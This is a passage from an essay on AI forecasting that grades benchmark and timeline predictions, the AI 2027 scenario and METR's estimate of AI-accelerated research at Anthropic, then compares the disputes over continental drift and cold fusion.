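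Todd, a panel member, also counted his own mistakes. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23 per cent by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53 per cent a year before that. Both of his forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

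He gives two main reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he placed his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster trend did not last. He also misjudged how scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2 to 4 per cent in a year. A forecaster who adds two points a year expects 12 per cent four years later, but one who doubles the score every year expects 64 per cent. Doubling has to stop as a score nears 100 per cent, but scores on many AI benchmarks start low enough for the two methods to give very different forecasts.

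Todd's ranking agrees with the tournament's AI results, but it is informal, and he has argued since early 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. Forecasters can also judge their own records poorly. Armstrong and colleagues had volunteers check Kurzweil's predictions from 1999, which did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Todd's verdict on his benchmark forecasts is more reliable because he gives numbers that anyone can check. His verdict on company leaders depends more on interpretation, since many of their predictions were too vague to grade.

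80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that company leaders know the most about the next generation of systems, though it also expects slower progress than they predict. Their knowledge gives them an advantage over university researchers, who have to guess what a laboratory's next model will do when the head of the laboratory may already have tried it.

### Forecasts that held up and forecasts that came too early

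Not everyone underestimated AI. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) includes predictions for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. Forecasters expected AI to close most of the gap between its 2024 performance and the best human performance during 2025. By May, OpenAI's o4-mini had passed the median human expert when it had 32 hours to work, so the optimism looked justified.

Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by 2026. Todd, who had agreed with them, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on as normal for a while. Yet AI sales and use both exceeded forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Experts had expected workers to use AI for about 4 per cent of work tasks by the end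 of 2025, but the figure was 5.7 per cent. Forecasters underestimated both what AI could do and how much people would pay for it, but their forecasts of GDP and jobs were still right because large economies change slowly.

The clearest failures of optimism are well-known predictions by prominent people. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted four as missed. The misses included Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by then. The one correct prediction was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. The ledger deliberately covers the highest-profile predictions, so its results are weak evidence about AI forecasts in general.

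It also counts a narrow miss as a miss. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so Amodei's forecast was early, much as Todd's rule would suggest. The fourth miss, Hinton's, was much worse. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. He was a leading expert on neural networks but an outsider to radiology, and the forecast also depended on what radiologists do all day.

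## The AI 2027 forecasters

Todd could not grade many of the company leaders' predictions because they were too vague. A small group outside academic AI has tried to avoid this problem by attaching dates and numbers to many of its forecasts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year.

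Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, trained in philosophy and worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research non-profit, before joining OpenAI, which he left in 2024. Eli Lifland had researched the robustness of AI systems and ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Thomas Larsen had worked on safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Romeo Dean was still studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who in 2015 had compiled a list of AI researchers worried about AI, rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

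The AI 2027 forecasters were outsiders by institution, since none of them held a research post at a university or an AI company when the scenario came out. Kokotajlo and Alexander were also outsiders by discipline. All the forecasters shared the leading laboratories' paradigm, expecting deep learning and more computation to keep working.

### The scenario of 2021

Kokotajlo had tried the method before, in *What 2026 looks like*, which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote an account of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that account had come true, and continued this way to 2026. He hoped this would stop him from choosing an ending first and arranging events to reach it.

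A story with ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given the ones before, has only an 11 per cent chance of being right throughout. Checking each step separately is therefore fairer than asking whether the whole story came true. Most of the outcomes below come from *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), an interview in which Kokotajlo went through the essay year by year.

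| Year in the essay | Kokotajlo's claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chatbots are fun to talk to but erratic | ChatGPT came out that November |
| 2023 | Training the largest models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and revenue covers it within about a year | OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $2 billion by the end of the year |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
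| 2024 | The United States and China fight over chips, with export controls | American controls began in 2022 |
| 2024 | Models that write notes to themselves work less well than people hoped | OpenAI's o1 reasoned this way successfully that September |
| 2025 | Developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer before they answer | Correct |
| 2025 | AI plays the board game Diplomacy as well as experts | Meta's Cicero did so in 2022, against people who did not know it was a machine |
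| 2026 | AI assistants do lucrative work, but world economic growth has not sped up | Correct |
| 2024–2026 | AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into political territories | This did not happen |

Kokotajlo was most accurate about what developers would do next with language models. He was much less accurate about politics and how fast companies could build chip factories. He told Collier that he had looked for the obvious next step at each stage and "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. He had also drawn on existing research into how quickly companies were scaling up their models, so his accuracy was partly due to that research.

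Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions, but that is Alexander's own blog, and he was promoting their joint work. Selection is another reason for caution, because Kokotajlo wrote his 2021 essay for a workshop on such scenarios, and people remember the one that turned out well. Even so, he published it before the events, and few other forecasts from that year are detailed enough to compare with it.

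### How the authors built AI 2027

The forecasters wrote AI 2027 in the same way, one period at a time, then scrapped the draft and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games where people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. They also built statistical models of when AI would automate coding and how soon superintelligence would follow. The story has two endings, one where AI companies keep racing and another where they slow down.

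Many readers took the title as the date by which the authors thought AGI would probably exist. In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027 had been their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can easily differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster gives AGI these chances of arriving:

| Year | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
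|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | – |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive, but their median is 2029, so they think AGI will probably not exist by the end of 2027. If they wrote a story about AGI arriving that year, they would be describing something they expected to come later, if at all.

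### Dismissal and criticism

Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario as a way to notice important questions, but added that nobody has a crystal ball. Other readers dismissed it as science fiction, and Collier told Kokotajlo that parts of it had struck her that way too. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI after Etzioni, told the New York Times that it did not seem grounded in scientific evidence. Calling a forecast science fiction is boundary-work and gives no reason to think it false. A better objection is that vivid detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to be true.

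The most detailed criticism came from another outsider, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI but knew how to judge a simulation. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the computer model that produced the forecast dates, which had only about 300 lines of code. Much of the critique concerned the assumption that AI's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially.

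Suppose AI can complete ten-minute tasks and the horizon doubles every five months. Ten doublings take 50 months and bring it to about 170 hours, roughly a working month. Now suppose that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first ten take only 33 months, and the total for any number of doublings, however large, never exceeds 50 months:

5 + 5(0.9) + 5(0.9)² + … = 5 / (1 − 0.9) = 50

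The curve reaches tasks of infinite length by month 50, even from a starting point of ten seconds. Choosing this curve therefore largely determines the date, and titotal found little justification for the choice. *The practical value of flawed models* describes running the same simulation and distrusting the curve enough to set its probability to about zero. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of titotal's critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

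The forecasters took the criticism well. Lifland checked the article by titotal, a physicist working in spare time, for errors before it appeared. In June 2025 he released a revised model that addressed some of the objections, though titotal thought most of them still stood. Farhadi's remark, by contrast, had given the forecasters nothing to correct. They also argued that theirs was the least bad model available, and that publishing it let other people find its faults. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't support the model's dates, and titotal's main worry was that people were making life decisions based on those dates.

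### The pace of progress

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario with events. Their main measure was a pace of progress, which is 1 if events keep up with the scenario and 0.5 if they move half as fast. For a milestone that AI has reached, it works out as:

pace = time the scenario allowed / time it actually took

When AI 2027 appeared in April 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June, two months later. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, so its value rose at about a third of the scenario's pace.

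OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. But AI 2027 had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5. Averaging over categories of prediction, the forecasters estimated that overall progress was at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75 per cent, but they thought this a worse guide and did not use it as their headline figure.

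AI 2027 has AI taking over coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. Superintelligence would move from 33 months after publication to 51, or mid-2029. The forecasters expected it to take about a year longer than that, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

The grade rose as more data came in. By July 2026 a preliminary analysis put it at about 75 per cent, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

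Some of the grades depended on the forecasters' own judgement. They had predicted that coding agents would take instructions through office chat programs such as Slack. They did not find especially heavy use of this kind, but judged the prediction correct in spirit because people were giving agents more autonomy. On time horizons, they reported that AI was progressing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had shown readers, which contained an error. They also published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction, so anyone who disagrees can redo the calculations.

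### Later, then sooner

The forecasters' predictions changed more than the grade did. They track a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The December 2025 dates in the table were later than their earlier ones, but much of the press had already taken the title as a firm prediction.

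| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the non-profit that Kokotajlo founded, attributes the April change partly to new measurements of time horizons. The forecasters lowered their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four or four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

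In August the forecasters added a method that avoids this problem. It uses the uplift, u, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo put the current u at 2, the doubling time at five months and the u needed for an Automated Coder at 20. For u − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. However, the starting figure relied partly on surveys of AI company staff, who may overrate their tools. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought those figures too low. Starting from a u of 1.2 moves the date to May 2029.

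### One laboratory at twice the speed

METR staff then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Anthropic combines benchmark results into an index of its models' capability. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR calculated this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR staff guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

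Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Counting 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 as AI's contribution gives the speed-up they used, about 1.7, and they estimated that this put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They define that milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

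*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling of the rate of progress implies a much greater change in how researchers work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. Training computation is growing no faster than before, so all the extra speed has to come from algorithms, which must improve two to three times as fast. If progress on algorithms depends equally on labour and on computers for experiments, and only labour increases, then doubling its rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Cotra guessed that the labour multiple was now nearer ten, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

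The evidence for all this is unusually hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders have to trust METR's reading of documents they cannot see, whereas in 2012 any vision researcher could see how ImageNet's organisers had scored the Toronto network.

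The 80 per cent figure matters most to the forecast, but the reasons for it are redacted. Progress can speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April, and attributed it to reasoning models. The boost from a new training method of that kind may fade, whereas automated research could keep speeding up progress, because each better AI could help build the next.

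### The evidence from Google DeepMind

A few weeks earlier, by contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), had concluded that there was no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI had automated some of the work, but people remained involved.

On 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements are compatible if AI is now doing work that keeps progress on its old trend as improvements get harder to find. Anthropic may also have been further ahead in automating research. Either way, one company's index is a weak basis for a forecast about the whole industry, and the lower estimate of 1.4 suggests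 that Anthropic's figure may not be typical.

### What the record supports

AI 2027's near-term forecasts deserve respect. Events moved at 65 to 90 per cent of the pace of a scenario that many readers had called science fiction, while most members of the large forecasting panels expected too little progress. But the near-term forecasts succeeded mainly by extending trends in revenue, computing power and test scores. The forecast of superintelligence depends on whether automated research accelerates itself for many months. Someone can be good at extending trends without being good at predicting that, and no result so far tests the second kind of forecast.

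The November revision also gives a reason to doubt the forecasters' model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave a 1.7-fold speed-up by November less than a 4 per cent chance. One of their new methods kept that model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, though the median moved later when they added an estimate of the speed-up in May. Because the model had given so little probability to what happened, the few remaining futures may be a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters suggested several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion. Most of their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

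Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepted METR's finding but was more cautious. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought forecasters who changed their minds only in November had been slow, because the companies had been describing such a speed-up for months.

Self-grading is risky even when the graders are honest, because they decide which predictions count, how to average them and when a prediction that was right only in spirit counts as correct. An independent grader could fix those rules before the 2027 results arrive. The forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the forecasters are campaigning for one, as are the heads of several AI companies. If a modest slowdown takes place and superhuman researchers do not appear, the forecasters will be able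 to say that their assumption did not hold, while critics will be able to say that the forecast was wrong. To settle that dispute, both sides would have to agree in advance on how much of a slowdown is substantial.

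## Continental drift and cold fusion

Nobody can yet check AI 2027's predictions about superintelligence, but other sciences have settled similar disputes, two of them with opposite outcomes. From 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener argued that continents move. Most geologists rejected the idea for decades, but he was right. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. Hundreds of laboratories tried to repeat the experiment, and within months most scientists had concluded that the two men were wrong. All three were respected researchers, and were outsiders only because their claims were about another discipline.

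### Wegener's argument

Nineteenth-century geologists thought that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled. Eduard Suess compared its mountains to the wrinkles on a drying apple. He thought that parts of the crust had also collapsed to form oceans, sinking land that had once joined Africa, India and South America. This would explain why the same fossils turn up in all three.

Oreskes, in *Continental Drift*, describes three discoveries that refuted this theory in the early twentieth century. Folded rocks in the Alps and the Appalachians showed that the crust had shortened by hundreds of miles, far more than cooling could produce. Physicists found that radioactive rocks generate heat, so the Earth might not be cooling steadily. Gravity measurements showed that mountains and continents float on denser rock, a condition called isostasy, so a continent could not sink to the ocean floor.

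Wegener reasoned from the fossils and the gravity measurements that if land had once connected the continents and could not have sunk, the continents must have been joined and moved apart. The coasts of Africa and South America fit each other, and he argued that rocks and mountain belts continue from one to the other, like lines of print across a torn newspaper. Ancient ice sheets had left deposits in parts of the southern continents that are now warm, which made sense if those lands had once been near the pole.

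### The American symposium

The American Association of Petroleum Geologists debated continental drift in New York on 15 November 1926. Willem van der Gracht, a Dutch geologist at an American oil company, organised the debate and favoured Wegener's side. The papers were published as *Theory of continental drift* (Van der Gracht, Willis, Chamberlin and colleagues, 1928). *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that the meeting mattered little compared with this book and a few senior geologists who were determined to end the discussion.

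One objection was that nothing could push a continent sideways. Chester Longwell of Yale wrote that geophysicists knew of only tiny horizontal forces. The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys was certain that the crust was too rigid to let continents through, according to The Mountain Mystery's *100 Years of Drift* (2016).

Longwell also showed that Australia fits neatly into the Arabian Sea, though nobody thought it had ever been there. This was a good argument against relying on coastlines, but Wegener had other evidence. Charles Schuchert, a Yale palaeontologist, conceded "striking similarities or identities" between the rocks and fossils of Africa and South America, but gave more weight to the many African reptiles that nobody had found in South America. Krill (2011), in *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century*, points out that palaeontologists normally avoid drawing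 conclusions from missing fossils, because the fossils may exist but not have been found.

Other critics attacked Wegener's method. Bailey Willis of Stanford thought his book read like the work of an advocate who collects whatever helps his case. Wegener's own paper in the volume is hard to reconcile with this criticism. In it, he listed deposits that geologists had reported as glacial near Boston and elsewhere in North America, from a period when his maps put those places in or near the tropics. He said the deposits would flatly contradict him if they were truly glacial, and asked American geologists to investigate. Krill reports that later work found no ice sheets there at that time.

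Critics also questioned Wegener's standing. Schuchert thought it wrong for "a stranger to the facts" to generalise from them. Edward Berry of Johns Hopkins wrote that Wegener "obviously does not know what geological climates were like", although Wegener was a meteorologist who had co-written a book on that subject. Rollin Chamberlin of Chicago repeated a colleague's remark that believing Wegener would mean forgetting 70 years of geology and starting again. But the book was not unanimous. Joseph Singewald, also of Johns Hopkins, found Wegener's reasoning not wholly convincing but thought the theory had "a great degree of probability".

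### Why Americans resisted

According to Oreskes, geologists proposed several mechanisms for continental drift in the 1920s, so textbooks are wrong when they say, as they usually do, that geologists rejected drift because it had no mechanism. The best came from Arthur Holmes, a British expert on radioactivity and the age of the Earth. He argued that radioactive heat makes the mantle, the rock beneath the crust, circulate slowly. Hot rock rises under the middle of an ocean and spreads sideways, carrying continents with it, then cools and sinks. Critics objected that earthquake waves travel through the mantle as they would through a rigid solid. Holmes replied that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under a steady push that lasts for millions of years. Scandinavia is still rising because its ice sheets melted and no longer weigh it down, which showed that the rock below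 does flow.

In 1927 Holmes submitted a paper on the idea to the American Journal of Science, but Schuchert, an editor there, rejected it. The full version came out in Glasgow in 1931 and did not change American opinion. Krill thinks most North American geologists never saw it, whereas Oreskes says Holmes's papers were widely read and cited.

Oreskes gives three other reasons for the Americans' hostility:

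- They believed that a good geologist collects observations first and weighs several hypotheses against them. Wegener seemed to have started with one grand theory and looked for support.
- They had adopted a version of isostasy in which the crust floats to a uniform depth and differs only in density. It predicted gravity across the United States very accurately. Drifting continents would crumple and thicken the crust, which this version did not allow.
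- They interpreted the past by assuming that it worked like the present, so tropical fossils meant tropical latitudes. If continents had moved, the present was a less reliable guide.

The second reason is the most respectable, since it rested on a successful theory. The first is less respectable, because American geologists applied the rule unevenly. In 1932 Schuchert and Willis proposed that narrow land bridges had once crossed the oceans and later sunk. American geologists widely accepted the bridges, even though the only evidence for them was the fossils they were supposed to explain.

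Another, simpler explanation may be that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where the best evidence was, as NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes. American and European reactions also differed only in degree. *The Reaction in Continental Europe to Wegener's Theory of Continental Drift* (2007) describes some violent rejections in Germany and general scepticism in France. Oreskes's account explains well why Americans were angrier than other geologists, but not why most of the others also waited until the 1960s to accept drift.

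### Stripes on the sea floor

The evidence that changed their minds came from magnetism. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the Earth's magnetic field and keep that direction once the rock is solid. In the 1950s two British groups used old rocks to work out where the magnetic poles had been when each rock formed, and found that the poles seemed to have wandered. If only the poles had moved, rocks of the same age on every continent would point to the same place. By the late 1950s results from India and Australia suggested that the continents themselves had moved.

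The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea of circulating rock. He proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges along the middle of the oceans, moves away on both sides, and sinks again at deep trenches. Geophysicists had meanwhile shown that the Earth's magnetic north and south poles swap places from time to time.

From these two ideas, Lawrence Morley in Canada, and Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain, predicted that the sea floor should carry parallel magnetic stripes, with the pattern on one side of a ridge mirroring the other. New rock at a ridge should record the direction of Earth's magnetic field as it forms, so rock formed after a reversal should record the opposite direction.

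The prediction can also be put in numbers. Geologists can date reversals from lavas on land. The last one happened about 780,000 years ago and an earlier one about 2.6 million years ago. If the sea floor moves away from a ridge at two centimetres a year on each side, the stripes should change direction at these distances:

| Reversal | Distance from the ridge, on both sides |
|---|---|
| 780,000 years ago | about 16 km |
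| 2.6 million years ago | about 52 km |

A single speed has to account for the position of every stripe, so each additional stripe makes a chance match less likely. The US Navy had paid for surveys of the sea floor for military reasons since the Second World War, so scientists could compare the prediction with measurements ships had already made. They had confirmed it by 1966.

This settled the matter for most geologists because the dates came from lavas on land and the stripes from instruments at sea, and nobody had collected either to support Wegener's theory. Theories of fixed continents and sunken land bridges gave no reason to expect such a pattern. Within two years, researchers had described the whole surface of the Earth as a set of rigid moving plates. Wegener was wrong that continents plough through the ocean floor, since each continent rides on a plate that usually includes some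 ocean floor. Jeffreys, who died in 1989, never accepted the theory.

### Fusion on a laboratory bench

Nuclear fusion joins two light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they normally fuse only at many millions of degrees, when they collide hard enough to touch. In 1989 American physicists were spending about $500 million a year on machines to achieve this, and no machine had yet produced a self-sustaining reaction.

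Fleischmann was a fellow of the Royal Society, and Pons headed the chemistry department at the University of Utah. McAllister (1992), in *Competition Among Scientific Disciplines in Cold Nuclear Fusion Research*, describes their apparatus, which had a palladium electrode and a platinum electrode in heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. An electric current split the water, and the palladium absorbed the deuterium. Fleischmann and Pons said the palladium eventually gave off more energy as heat than they had put in as electricity. Pons reported that the best cells produced 4.5 watts for each watt put in.

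In one measurement, each cubic centimetre of palladium gave off more than ten watts of excess heat for over 120 hours, or about 4.3 million joules in total. A chemical reaction releases around one electronvolt per atom, so all the atoms in a cubic centimetre of palladium would release about 11,000 joules. The reported heat was about 400 times that. If the measurement was right, it was reasonable to suspect a nuclear source.

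### The missing neutrons

Two deuterium nuclei can fuse in two common ways, which are about equally likely:

deuterium + deuterium → helium-3 + neutron + 3.27 MeV

deuterium + deuterium → tritium + proton + 4.03 MeV

An MeV is a million electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. The average of the two energies is 3.65 MeV, or about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Ten watts is ten joules a second, so the number of fusions needed each second is

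10 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

Half of these fusion reactions should release a neutron, which gives nearly 10¹³ neutrons a second from each cubic centimetre, enough to have killed anyone in the room. Fleischmann and Pons reported about 10⁴, nearly a billion times fewer.

Fleischmann and Pons suggested that they had found an unknown kind of fusion. John Bockris, a chemist at Texas A&M University, proposed instead that palladium somehow favours the reaction that produces tritium over the one that releases a neutron. For this to fit the figures, the neutron-releasing reaction would have to account for fewer than one fusion in a billion instead of one in two. The other reaction would also have to produce more than 10¹³ atoms of tritium a second, and tritium is radioactive and easy to detect in such quantities. The simpler explanation was that the heat measurements were wrong.

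### Failed replications

Laboratories all over the world tried to build the apparatus, which cost only a few thousand dollars, without waiting for this argument to settle the question. They had few details to go on. Pownall (2009), in *Demarcating Science*, recounts that some researchers studied video of the press conference and used the width of Pons's wrist to estimate the size of the cell. Pownall believes that cold fusion is real, but describes problems with the first confirmations, including a loose wire in one laboratory and poor calibration in another.

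At the American Physical Society meeting in Baltimore on 1 May, Nathan Lewis, a chemist at Caltech, reported experiments suggesting that Fleischmann and Pons had misjudged the heat because they had not stirred their cells. Groups at Yale and at Britain's Harwell laboratory also found no convincing sign of fusion. A team at MIT argued that the gamma rays reported from Utah did not have the energy that fusion would produce.

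The US Department of Energy asked a panel to review the claims. Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist, and John Huizenga, a professor of physics and chemistry at Rochester, chaired it. In November the panel reported that it had found no convincing evidence that the heat came from a nuclear process or would lead to a useful source of energy. It opposed a special programme or research centre, but recommended "modest support" for careful experiments through ordinary grants. According to Pownall, American government funding then became almost impossible to get and most leading journals refused papers on the subject. Funders had responded similarly to ALPAC's advice on machine translation, acting on the criticism and ignoring the recommendation to continue.

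### Who was competent to judge

Gieryn, whose book includes a chapter on the affair called "The (Cold) Fusion of Science, Mass Media, and Politics", argues that a claim gains or loses authority largely after it leaves the laboratory, when other people use mental "maps" of what counts as science to decide whom to believe. Cold fusion left the laboratory unusually early because the University of Utah, which wanted the patents and knew of a rival group nearby, announced it at a press conference before other scientists could read a paper. Reporters, members of Congress and thousands of scientists therefore had to choose whom to believe before they could examine the evidence.

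Chemists claimed cold fusion as a success for their own field. In April the president of the American Chemical Society told a crowd of 7,000 that physicists' fusion machines were too expensive and ambitious, and that "chemists have come to the rescue". Pons showed a slide of his cell in a plastic dishpan and called it the "U-1 Utah tokamak", after the giant machines in which physicists confine hot gas. Later that month, he and Fleischmann went to Congress with university officials to ask for at least $25 million. A subcommittee had already voted to move $5 million from conventional fusion research to cold fusion, but the full committee later reversed this.

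Physicists answered that measuring neutrons and gamma rays was their area of expertise. This was partly a fair point, since the physicist Frank Close, whom McAllister quotes, heard Pons lecture confidently on the chemistry but get basic physics wrong. But at the Baltimore meeting, the theoretical physicist Steven Koonin blamed "the incompetence and delusions" of the two chemists, and the audience applauded. In Gieryn's terms this was expulsion, and critics could make the case against the experiment without it.

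The press was also a party to the cold fusion dispute. *Scientists and the media in search of a healthier symbiosis* separates the technical dispute from the one over who decides when the public may hear of a result and how important it is. Announcing the claim early made it famous, but also gave colleagues less time in which they might have found the errors privately.

McAllister compared the affair with an earlier false alarm to see what the rivalry between disciplines had added to it. In 1957 physicists at Harwell detected neutrons from a machine called ZETA, and in 1958 they announced in Nature that they had achieved fusion. The laboratory's director was "90 percent certain". Another team at Harwell measured the neutrons' energies, found that they did not fit the claim, and thanked the first team for its help. The laboratory withdrew the claim, and nobody accused anyone else of being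 deluded.

McAllister doubts that better data alone can explain how the cold fusion dispute ended, because scientists first had to agree on which data to trust, and physicists had the advantage in deciding that. The ZETA case is evidence against this view, since the physicists had no rival discipline to defeat, yet the claim still collapsed within months when the neutron evidence turned out to be wrong. Lewis, whose results did much to discredit cold fusion in 1989, was himself a chemist. Professional rivalry probably explains the contempt for cold fusion better than it explains why scientists rejected it.

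### The re-examination of 2019

Cold fusion research continued on a small scale, mostly among people who already believed in it. Google later paid a team from several institutions, led by the chemical engineer Curtis Berlinguette, to investigate it again in case the earlier rejection had been premature. *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019), published in Nature, reported no evidence of the effect.

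The team thought scepticism was justified but left the question open. Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* explains that researchers in the 1990s had reported excess heat only when they packed the palladium with hydrogen beyond a certain threshold, a state that is hard to hold steady long enough to measure. The team therefore wanted more work under those conditions. This caution is correct, because no finite set of failures can rule out every possible condition, but it gives no reason to believe in the effect.

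The team also hoped to learn something useful about hydrogen in metals. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball judges that a later paper in Nature has vindicated this hope. The paper's experiment fired fast deuterium nuclei into palladium, so it did not repeat what Fleischmann and Pons said they had done.

### No mechanism, no acceptance?

Critics in both disputes questioned the proponents' credentials, and had some grounds for doing so. Wegener had compiled his geological evidence from other people's publications, and Fleischmann and Pons were weak on nuclear physics. Anyone who judged by credentials alone would have rejected all three men and been wrong about Wegener.

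Other people's measurements were a better guide. Drift gained support from the South African geologist Alexander du Toit, who compared rocks on both sides of the Atlantic in the 1920s, then from British students of magnetism, and then from naval surveys. Cold fusion lost support as researchers improved their controls. The amount of testing also matters. Hundreds of laboratories could test cold fusion in weeks, so their failures were strong evidence against it. Testing drift properly took ships, magnetometers and decades, so the lack of proof in 1930 was much weaker evidence. Geologists could reasonably withhold belief then, but they had no good reason to reject a paper like Holmes's.

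Neither case supports the rule, which some scientists follow, that a missing mechanism is sufficient grounds for rejecting a claim. Holmes supplied essentially the right mechanism for drift, but most geologists still rejected it for over 30 years, until the magnetic evidence arrived. Theorists also offered mechanisms for cold fusion, but these could not make up for the failure of others to reproduce the effect. Van der Gracht gave a counterexample to the rule in the 1928 volume. Geologists had once denied that huge sheets of rock could have slid over one another in the Alps. They now accepted it because they had mapped the sheets, although how the sheets had moved was still "almost as much a riddle" as before.

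A conflict with established theory should still raise the amount of evidence people ask for, and raise it more when the theory has been well tested in the relevant conditions. Physicists had measured fusion between deuterium nuclei for decades and knew how many neutrons it produces. Jeffreys's objection to drift depended on how rock behaves under pressure for millions of years, which nobody had measured, and the rise of land in Scandinavia since the ice age already suggested that he was wrong.

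## How often rejected ideas turn out to be right

Most rejected claims are dropped with little public attention, and historians seldom write about them. The exceptions include continental drift, famous because the outsider was right, and cold fusion, famous because the outsiders failed so publicly.

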